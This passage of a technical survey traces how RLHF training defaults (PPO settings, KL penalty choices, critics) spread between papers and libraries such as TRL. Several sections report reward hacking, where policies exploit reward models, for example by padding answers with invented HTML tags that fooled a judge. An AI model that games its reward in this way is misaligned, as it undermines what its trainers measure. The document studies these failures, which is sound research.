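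This may be only a difference in notation. The second number in such a formula usually stands for the variance, while the standard functions for setting initial weights take the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. If the paper's $1/(d+1)$ is a variance, it matches the code's standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. But a programmer who entered the printed value as a standard deviation without checking the released code would have started with weights about 45 times too small.

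### One block of settings from 2020 to 2026

The 2024 reproduction has a table with a column headed "Default Value". The column lists the Stiennon paper's beta of 0.05, gamma of 1, lambda of 0.95 and four epochs per batch, plus a clip range of 0.2, which was missing from that paper. Later users could copy all five settings from this one table.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), Zeng, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to learn a reward model from example answers alone, without human comparisons, and tested it partly on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They wrote that they followed the reproduction's settings and code. Their PPO table has the same "Default Value" heading as the reproduction's table and repeats 13 of its 14 rows, leaving out only the number of episodes. They reported a minimal random search over settings and said that they "mostly follow standard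 and readily available settings" where they could.

They also used two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the reproduction. The PPO model wrote their 10,000 example summaries, and the reward model served as one of their measures of quality. Keeping the same task, model family and settings made their results easier to compare with earlier ones, but the same beta may not have suited the new method, which repeatedly retrains the reward model on comparisons between a strong model's summaries and the policy's own. The settings did not guarantee stable training even in the reproduction. In two of the runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the policy drifted so far from the SFT model that it began to run words together, and the judge preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' less than 20 percent of the time.

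By mid-2026 the block of settings was also in TRL. Hugging Face had replaced the old PPO program with one that follows the 2024 reproduction and uses a fixed beta of 0.05 instead of an adaptive one. In the table, one line of settings descends from the Ziegler paper and another from the Stiennon paper, and TRL switched from the first to the second.

| Source | Beta | Gamma | Lambda | Epochs per batch | Clip range | PPO learning rate |
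|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | Adaptive | 1 | Not stated | 4 | Not stated | $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Hugging Face, TRL 0.1.1 | Adaptive, from 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in code, $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ in text |
| Hugging Face, TRL 0.11.4 | Adaptive, from 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| EasyDeL, older version | Adaptive, from 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
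| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | Not stated | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (1.3B), $7 \times 10^{-6}$ (6.7B) |
| Hugging Face, 2024 reproduction | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Hugging Face, TRL in mid-2026 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.2 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Hugging Face tested the new program on summarizing Reddit posts, using the 1-billion-parameter SFT and reward models from the reproduction. GPT-4o mini judged the trained model's summaries better 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the SFT model's. This is good evidence that the program works but weak evidence that the values suit other tasks, since they came from the same task used in the test.

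One TRL default still comes from that task. Stiennon and colleagues kept only example summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that they could compare summaries of similar length. Pythia divides text into tokens slightly differently from GPT-2, and the longest example came to 53 tokens. The new PPO program also generates 53 tokens by default, even when the user is training a model to answer medical questions. Most users will probably notice that their model's answers break off after about 40 words and change the setting. A poor choice of lambda is harder to notice, so it is more likely to stay in place.

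At least one setting in the reproduction's table did not reach the library. The reproduction set Adam's epsilon to $10^{-5}$ to stay close to OpenAI's setup. TRL's PPO configuration uses PyTorch's default of $10^{-8}$, and the command that Hugging Face published for its test does not change it. Hugging Face had studied this setting closely, and its 2023 post found that a smaller effective epsilon makes early updates more aggressive.

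### Citing, checking and copying silently

Zeng and colleagues cited the reproduction for their settings. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly justified their choice about the critic by citing earlier work. Such citations let readers trace a setting to whatever evidence supports it, but they add no new evidence. The support for the five-number block is uneven. Stiennon and colleagues varied beta in some of their experiments, but they reported no comparison of different values for lambda or the number of epochs.

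Other teams checked the settings they inherited. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) adopted one inherited choice in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for testing RLHF methods cheaply, after trying it in their own runs. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the rewards, so for the 2024 reproduction Hugging Face trained models with and without this step. Whitening produced shorter summaries that the judge chose less often, although the two versions did about equally well when summaries of similar length were compared. The team treated the step as optional, and it is off by default in TRL.

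When a library includes a setting without explaining its origin, users may never learn that someone chose it. EasyDeL's older PPO configuration describes what each setting does but not where the values came from, and the only clue to their source is a leftover project name. If researchers used such a library and did not list their settings, their paper would leave even less of a trace.

No one seems to have published a count of how often users leave library defaults unchanged. Researchers could make one from the configuration files that some users upload with their trained models. But people who share these files may differ from those who don't, and a user who kept a default may have tested alternatives first. Without such a count, the documents can show that particular projects copied particular values, but not how common the practice is.

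### When a library changes its mind

Default values differ between libraries. In verl, a library that began at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, the clip range is the familiar 0.2, but verl's *Config Explanation* lists one PPO epoch per batch, where TRL has four.

When one library changes a default, copies of it in other libraries can stay the same. TRL originally set beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty, to 0.04 for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer method that replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. TRL later changed beta to 0, after several teams had trained models successfully without a KL penalty. In mid-2026, EasyDeL's default was still 0.04. In verl, the KL term is off by default, but a comment in its configuration has instructions to turn it on for GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.001. Researchers who followed the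 suggested GRPO settings in these three libraries would therefore have used KL penalties of quite different strengths, possibly without knowing it.

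## The KL penalty

The KL penalty involves five choices: whether to use one, how strong to make it, which model to use as the reference policy, how to estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and whether to subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. The early language-model papers mostly agreed on these choices, except for the strength, but later researchers have changed all five.

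| Choice | Early papers | Later alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a penalty | Yes | No penalty, in much reasoning training |
| Strength (beta) | 0.001 to 0.1, or adjusted during training | 0.001 to 0.04 in common GRPO settings |
| Reference policy | Frozen copy of the starting model | A copy that researchers update at intervals |
| Estimator | Logarithm of the probability ratio ("K1") | A steadier formula ("K3") |
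| Position | In the reward | In the loss |

### Origin and stated purposes

The penalty came to language models from control theory. In KL control, an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a policy it already has. Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied this idea to generated sequences in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They first trained a network to imitate examples, such as melodies, and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. With $p$ for the imitating network and $q$ for the new policy, they maximized

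$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]/c - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Multiplying this by the constant $c$ gives the later RLHF objective, so $c$ is beta under another name.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) turned to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Their models learned from a fixed batch of chats with people and could not try out new replies during training. A policy trained this way can drift toward replies that the data provides no evidence about. A reward model is similarly unreliable on text unlike its training data.

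Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for adopting the penalty. Two concerned exploration and the reward model's reliability, and Stiennon and colleagues repeated them a year later. The third applied only to the style tasks, where labelers judged how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was. The team relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the task's definition. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave only the reason about the reward model. They wanted to limit over-optimization, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

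### The first evidence

In a controlled test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, replacing the human labelers with a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews to recognize positive sentiment. The policy answered every sample passage with the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score equivalent to a 99.97 percent probability of being positive.

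The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output without comparing it to a reference policy. The model still produced gibberish, with about the same score. The penalty's benefit in this test therefore came from keeping the output close to ordinary text, not from variety alone. But this was an extreme case, because the classifier's score didn't depend on whether the text made sense.

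A coding mistake in the same project showed that the penalty preserves fluency but not good behavior. A bug reversed the reward, while the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text even when the opening passage was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that a fixed beta gave inconsistent results. Two runs with the same beta and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target distance and adjusted beta after each batch:

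$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The targets were 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for descriptive continuations and 10 for cheerful ones. Suppose the target is 6 and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the formula clips to 0.2, so beta rises by 2 percent, the maximum for one update. At that rate, beta takes 35 updates to double. The controller adjusts the penalty per nat to hold the policy at a chosen distance from the reference policy, whereas a fixed beta lets that distance vary.

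The best early evidence about how strong the penalty should be comes from an appendix to the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with a range of betas and had people rate the outputs from 1 to 7. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. A beta of 0 did badly even though the models also trained on ordinary pretraining text, which one might expect to keep them fluent without a penalty.

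The team also tested whether a stronger penalty could replace the pretraining text in restoring the reading-comprehension scores that RLHF had lowered. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without that text and raised beta as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. They also used the original GPT-3 as the reference policy instead of the SFT model. The scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Staying close to a model's output on one set of prompts evidently doesn't preserve all of its other abilities.

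### What beta means

The value of beta has a precise meaning if training runs to completion. For a single prompt, the policy should maximize the average of $r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over its own answers. Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two terms combine into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of the fraction does not sum to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its sum, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

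$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy does not affect $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

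Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to check their training. After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, the policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves toward, and a real run may stop well before reaching it.

It also shows that the effect of beta depends on the scale of the reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy favors the higher-reward answer by odds of $e^{0.1/\beta}$ to 1. Those odds are about 7 to 1 when beta is 0.05 and about 148 to 1 when beta is 0.02. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten.

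For a reward model with the pairwise loss, a gap of 0.1 means the model predicts that labelers would choose the better answer only 52.5 percent of the time. A beta of 1 would give the optimal policy the same odds as the labelers. At 0.02, the optimal policy turns that slight preference into a near certainty, even if the gap comes from an error in the reward model.

With Anthropic's beta of 0.001, the same gap gives odds greater than $10^{43}$ to 1, so the penalty hardly restrains the optimal policy. Bai and colleagues kept the penalty in their recipe, one of the four founding ones, but acknowledged in 2022 that it had little effect and might not be needed. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the reference policy, which made the deduction less than 0.1. The main limits on their policies were the length and speed of training.

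### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens as the penalty weakens. They trained summarization policies with different betas against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with the Reddit users' own summaries. With light optimization, people liked the summaries more. With further optimization, the reward model predicted that the summaries would keep improving, but people liked them less and less. Eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

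Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern more systematically at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against the proxies and measured the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

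$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score rises at first and then falls as the logarithm grows. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, let the policy go further before quality declined.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found little reason to use it. A stronger penalty left the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same as without a penalty. Ending the run early had a similar effect and required no penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their other settings, but it still cast doubt on the penalty's main justification just as the InstructGPT recipe was spreading.

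A later experiment, however, found that the penalty had a benefit beyond that of early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the instructions from AlpacaFarm and stopped each run early according to its win rate. Adding the penalty raised the final win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. The two studies used different models, judges and algorithms, so the disagreement doesn't show that Gao and colleagues made a mistake, but it weakens any general claim that early stopping can replace the penalty.

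In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that whether the penalty can fail completely depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Suppose one answer in 100 million gets a score 10,000 points too high. A policy that writes such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by 100, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.13 nats. With a beta of 0.05, the penalty deducts less than 0.01. The policy gets a huge reward while remaining almost identical to the reference policy, and its answers are no better.

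Kwa and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and unrelated to real quality, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy keep improving. When they searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails, so the problem is more of a concern for future rewards than for current ones. Their work also shows that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee that a policy isn't exploiting its reward.

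### Changing the reference policy

As the policy improves, the KL penalty keeps pulling it back toward a frozen reference policy that is by then much worse. One alternative is to replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals.

In theory, resetting the reference policy has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The first round of training produces $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, before rescaling. If that becomes the new reference policy, the second round produces $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as a single round with $\beta/2$. After $i$ rounds, the result is the same as a single round with $\beta/i$.

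Ackermann and colleagues found that practice differed from this theory. They returned to Reddit summarization, used a gold reward model in place of people, and trained policies with GRPO. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, no fixed beta in the range they tried matched resets. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the Reddit user's own.

| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
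|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The theory assumes that every round reaches its optimum, but the result of real training depends on the route the policy takes. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long rounds let the policy settle where small changes to its weights make little difference to the reward. In their runs, the reward model also scored the policy's output more accurately at such points, so each new round began with a more reliable reward. Their explanation is plausible, and it supports their own method, which steers training toward these regions directly. Resets also take many more training steps, which the win rates do not reflect.

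The advantage did not carry over to the AlpacaFarm instructions, where resets won 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 percent of comparisons for the three model sizes, against 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent for an ordinary penalty. The wider evidence supports trying resets but not making them the new default. A researcher who had tested only Reddit summaries would have concluded that the frozen reference policy was a serious mistake.

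### The estimator and its position

The two remaining choices sound like technicalities, but they can determine whether training works at all. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models, because that would mean summing over every possible answer. Libraries estimate it from the tokens the policy actually writes. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The two common estimators are

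$$\text{K1} = -\log \rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

K1, the logarithm in the original penalty, and K3, from a 2020 blog post by Schulman, both estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Suppose the policy picks between two tokens with equal probability, while the reference policy gives them 25 and 75 percent. The true divergence is 0.144. K1 gives 0.69 when the policy picks the first token and −0.41 when it picks the second, while K3 gives 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.144, but many researchers prefer K3 because it varies much less and never goes negative.

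Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that an estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. When the estimate is part of the reward, the training algorithm treats it as a score and makes answers with large penalties less likely. When it is part of the loss, the software instead calculates how changing the weights would change the estimate on the sampled tokens. That calculation ignores how changing the weights also changes which tokens the policy will write.

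When K1 is used as a loss term, its gradient ignores how changing the policy changes which tokens are sampled, and the penalty's whole average effect comes from that part. The remaining pushes on individual tokens cancel on average because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1, so K1 in the loss adds random noise but no penalty on average. K3 in the loss does pull the policy toward the reference policy, but its average gradient is that of a different divergence, which weights each token by the reference policy's probabilities instead of the current policy's.

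Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with betas from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and position | Average push on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Toward the reference policy, but by a different measure | Stable |

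Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave better models. At a beta of 0.05, its advantage for Qwen averaged 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not in the training. For Llama, the advantage was 16 percent on mathematics and under 4 percent on the science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 53 percent would count as 6 percent. The team also measured how far each kind of model had moved from its starting point and how varied its answers were, but neither explained the difference.

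Using K1 in the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did, works better than the newer practice of using K3 in the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO with K3 in the loss in 2024, and this setting spread with the algorithm. Researchers who adopted it replaced a sound default with a worse one, so a survey of defaults needs to examine newer settings as well as old ones.

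### Reasoning training without a penalty

By 2025, many researchers were training models to reason with a verifiable reward, where a rule checks, for example, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Some of them dropped the KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained base models with PPO and reported its best results without any KL term. The team noted that dropping the term also removes a setting that is hard to tune and saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the reference copy alone takes about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

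DAPO, the reasoning recipe that raised PPO's upper clip limit, also omitted the penalty. Its developers argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so limiting that distance makes little sense. They measured the effects of most of their other changes one at a time, but not the effect of this one. When Hugging Face explained why TRL's default beta for GRPO is 0, it cited both projects, among others, as evidence that the penalty isn't essential. With a beta of 0, the library doesn't load a reference model, so training is faster and takes less memory.

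The length of the answers supports DAPO's argument because the penalty adds up over tokens. If the policy differs from the reference policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token and beta is 0.05, a 48-token summary accumulates 0.48 nats and loses 0.024 points. A 4,000-token solution accumulates 40 nats and loses 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer when that reward is 1. A beta from the summarization work can be far too strong for long reasoning.

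The formula for the optimal policy also shows how the penalty limits improvement. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time and a correct answer earns 1 point. With a beta of 1, the optimal policy solves it only 2.7 percent of the time. With a beta of 0.3, it solves it 22 percent of the time, and with 0.1, 99.6 percent. A strong penalty therefore holds the policy back most on problems it could rarely solve before training, where it has the most to learn.

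Experiments support this reasoning, at least for mathematics and code. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, lower betas gave higher scores. When they trained a smaller Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty beat all the runs with a beta of 0.1.

### Learned rewards and verifiable rewards

The original reasons for the KL penalty explain why it might help with a learned reward model but hurt with a rule that checks answers. A learned reward model is still less reliable on strange text, as Ziegler and colleagues described, and the penalty helps keep the policy where the model is reliable. A rule is as accurate for strange text as for ordinary text, so the policy doesn't need that restriction.

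Ackermann and colleagues came close to isolating this difference. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. In one version, a rule checked the answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and scored the solution from 1 to 5. The table combines these results with the AlpacaFarm runs, which used a reward model.

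| Reward | Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (win rate on instructions) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language-model judge (mathematics accuracy) | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Rule (mathematics accuracy) | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
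| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

In the judge experiments, policies trained without the penalty learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge mistakenly scored highly. The larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent, a collapse that the penalty prevented. When a rule gave the reward instead, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points. The mathematics problems were the same in both cases, so the source of the reward mattered more than the subject.

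These models are small, and a stronger judge would be harder to exploit. The team's own method, gradient regularization, also beat the KL penalty in all seven rows of the table. It penalizes sharp changes in the reward instead of distance from a reference policy. The evidence for learned rewards therefore supports using some protection against over-optimization, and the KL penalty is the best known of several options.

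A rule-based reward doesn't remove every problem either. Ackermann and colleagues used one, with no KL penalty, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics. After the first 250 steps, the model kept improving on the easiest fifth of the questions, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. Gradient regularization prevented the decline, but the team did not report whether a KL penalty would have done so here.

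Another reason to keep the penalty is that it can stabilize asynchronous training, which large companies often use to avoid idle hardware. Some processors generate answers while others update the policy, so the answers come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, using answers up to 5, 10 or 20 updates out of date. Training became unstable without a penalty, but a beta of only 0.005 kept it stable, provided that K1 was in the reward or K3 in the loss. Because the task had a verifiable reward, the penalty was compensating for old data and not for errors in the reward. The original papers did not mention this purpose, and a researcher who tests the penalty only with fresh answers will not see it.

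Developers of open-weight models differ on whether to keep the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) and Olmo (the Allen Institute for AI) dropped it when training with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team at Moonshot AI kept it for stability. DeepSeek also kept it, but in the technical report for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) the company corrected GRPO's K3 estimator because the original could make training unstable. It also reported that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none at all can work better in mathematics. The developers of the strongest closed models publish far less about their training, so it is unclear whether their 2026 models use a penalty.

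DeepSeek's finding is a direct reason not to generalize from mathematics. A rule can check the answers to mathematics problems, and most of the published experiments used fresh or nearly fresh data. A default of 0 is reasonable under those conditions. But TRL's GRPO program also accepts learned reward models, and a user who supplies one gets no penalty unless they set it themselves. With the same reward model, TRL's PPO program uses a default beta of 0.05. TRL's default penalty thus depends on the algorithm, although the experiments suggest that the kind of reward and the age of the data matter more.

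## The separate critic

PPO's critic is a model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. Researchers have asked whether it should share weights with the policy, and whether training needs a critic at all. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the other, since a separate critic may still be useful even if a shared one damages the policy.

### Sharing weights with the policy

Stiennon and colleagues replaced the shared critic in OpenAI's 2019 code with a separate network the same size as the policy. They did this to keep critic updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training.

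The critic learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. In a shared network, this also changes the layers that the policy uses to generate text, and the changes can be large at first because an untrained critic makes large errors. The 2019 code starts the critic's output layer at zero, which protects the shared layers only during the first update. While the output weights are zero, the layers below don't affect the prediction, so training the critic doesn't change them, but the first update makes those weights nonzero.

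The 2020 paper's evidence is one appendix graph comparing the reward that the two designs reached. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that separate networks clearly did better, but they measured the reward model's score, not people's preferences. A separate critic could also start from the reward model's weights, which a shared one could not, so some of the gain may have come from a better starting point. They didn't say whether they controlled for this. They acknowledged that a second network takes more memory.

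Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft came close to repeating the experiment in *Efficient RLHF* (2023). They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small add-on matrices. In one version, the policy and critic shared a set of add-on matrices, and in the other each had its own. Both versions started from the same model, so the starting point can't explain the difference in their results. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version's answers to those of the other methods in the study.

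| Task | Shared add-on weights | Separate add-on weights |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| Assistant dialogue | 52.1% | 51.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| StackExchange answers | 40.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | 46.5% | 55.5% |

The largest gap was on Reddit summaries, the task in the original experiment. Separate weights also did better on average with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, by 52.3 to 47.5 percent. The second set of add-on weights raised memory use only from 67.9 to 71.1 gigabytes. The larger model in the 2020 paper also had about 7 billion parameters, so this result supports the original finding but doesn't extend it to much larger models.

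Separate networks also did better in other kinds of training. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) tested a method that learns from a fixed dataset. Models with separate networks beat those with a shared one in 63 or 75 percent of comparisons, depending on another design choice. In *FLaRe* (2024), a robotics project, sharing most of the network reduced the success rate on a fetching task to zero. But so did removing any of the project's other stabilizing measures, so this training setup was fragile in general.

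A separate network may not be the only solution. *SAPO* (2026) uses one language model, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, as both policy and critic. It scales down the critic's targets so that learning them disturbs the policy less. The team removed four components one at a time, and removing this scaling lowered the success rate most. This result fits Stiennon and colleagues' explanation of the damage but suggests a way to prevent it that uses fewer computing resources.

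This question is easy to confuse with a different problem in the 2019 project. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times, without success, to train the policy and the *reward model* as one network. They blamed the imbalance between at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. A critic doesn't have this imbalance, because it learns from every answer the policy writes.

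A separate critic can also be smaller than the policy. For the largest InstructGPT model, it was only about 3 percent as large.

### What a baseline does

To see whether training needs a critic, it helps to start with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992 that can work without one. After the policy writes answer $y$ and receives reward $R$, REINFORCE changes the policy's weights in the direction

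$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The baseline $b$ estimates the reward without depending on the answer.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two summaries, and the better one scores 11 and the other 10. One number, the log-odds of the better summary, controls the choice. Without a baseline, sampling the better summary raises this number by 5.5 and sampling the other lowers it by 5. The average change is an increase of 0.25, but each individual change is at least 20 times as large. If a baseline of 10.5 is subtracted from the scores, either sample raises the number by exactly 0.25, so the average stays the same and the variation between samples disappears.

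PPO's critic provides such a baseline for every partial answer, and that is its only role when lambda is 1. A lambda below 1 adds bootstrapping, in which the critic's later predictions partly replace the actual outcome. This reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the updates.

### Four answers to one prompt

The policy can also get a baseline by writing several answers to the same prompt. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues tested a leave-one-out baseline, in which each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. For $k$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the advantage, meaning the credit an answer receives, is

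$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

GRPO instead subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the Reddit post about the beach date, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. For the first summary, the leave-one-out baseline is the average of the other three scores, or about 0.27, so its advantage is about 0.93. All four scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.54.

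| Reward | Leave-one-out baseline | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.3 | −0.56 |
| −0.2 | 0.73 | −0.93 | −0.7 | −1.30 |

Before the division by the standard deviation, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor of 4/3. The division changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to others, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it. If all four answers get the same reward, both methods give them an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

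Both methods also give every token in an answer the same credit, whereas a critic can reward one phrase and penalize another. Training can still work because a helpful phrase appears more often in high-scoring answers, so its credit adds up over many samples. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further reason, which is that attention connects each token to earlier ones, so calculating the weight changes already passes some credit backward. But the paper applies this argument to PPO as well, so the argument doesn't explain when a critic would help.

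### Why many developers dropped the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that PPO's critic reduces noise in the updates, which is mostly not a problem for pretrained language models. An agent learning a game from scratch has very noisy updates because it acts almost at random. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so reducing noise further may not be worth the bias the critic introduces.

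They tested this by training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data with lambda at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with lambda. This is evidence against bootstrapping but not against critics, since the best version, with lambda at 1, still used a learned baseline. In wider tests on dialogue and Reddit summaries, REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, and the leave-one-out method also beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. PPO is hard to tune, as they noted, so part of the gap may come from its settings.

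The bigger change came when DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, most open-source developers abandoned critics after R1's success. They cited lower memory use, simpler code and critics' unreliable predictions.

PPO usually keeps four models in memory but trains only two of them, the policy and the critic. Training a model takes extra memory for gradients and optimizer state, so dropping a full-size critic saves well over a quarter of the memory that the four models need. However, the policy then has to generate several answers to each prompt.

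The accuracy argument for dropping the critic was weaker. R1 showed that a model could learn to reason without a critic, but not that a critic would have made the model worse. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the 2025 project that dropped the KL penalty, trained with PPO and also got good results. Wei and colleagues point out that most comparisons of the two approaches used a single batch size and a narrow set of tasks. Researchers therefore probably dropped the critic more to save memory and simplify training than to improve accuracy.

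### When a critic helps

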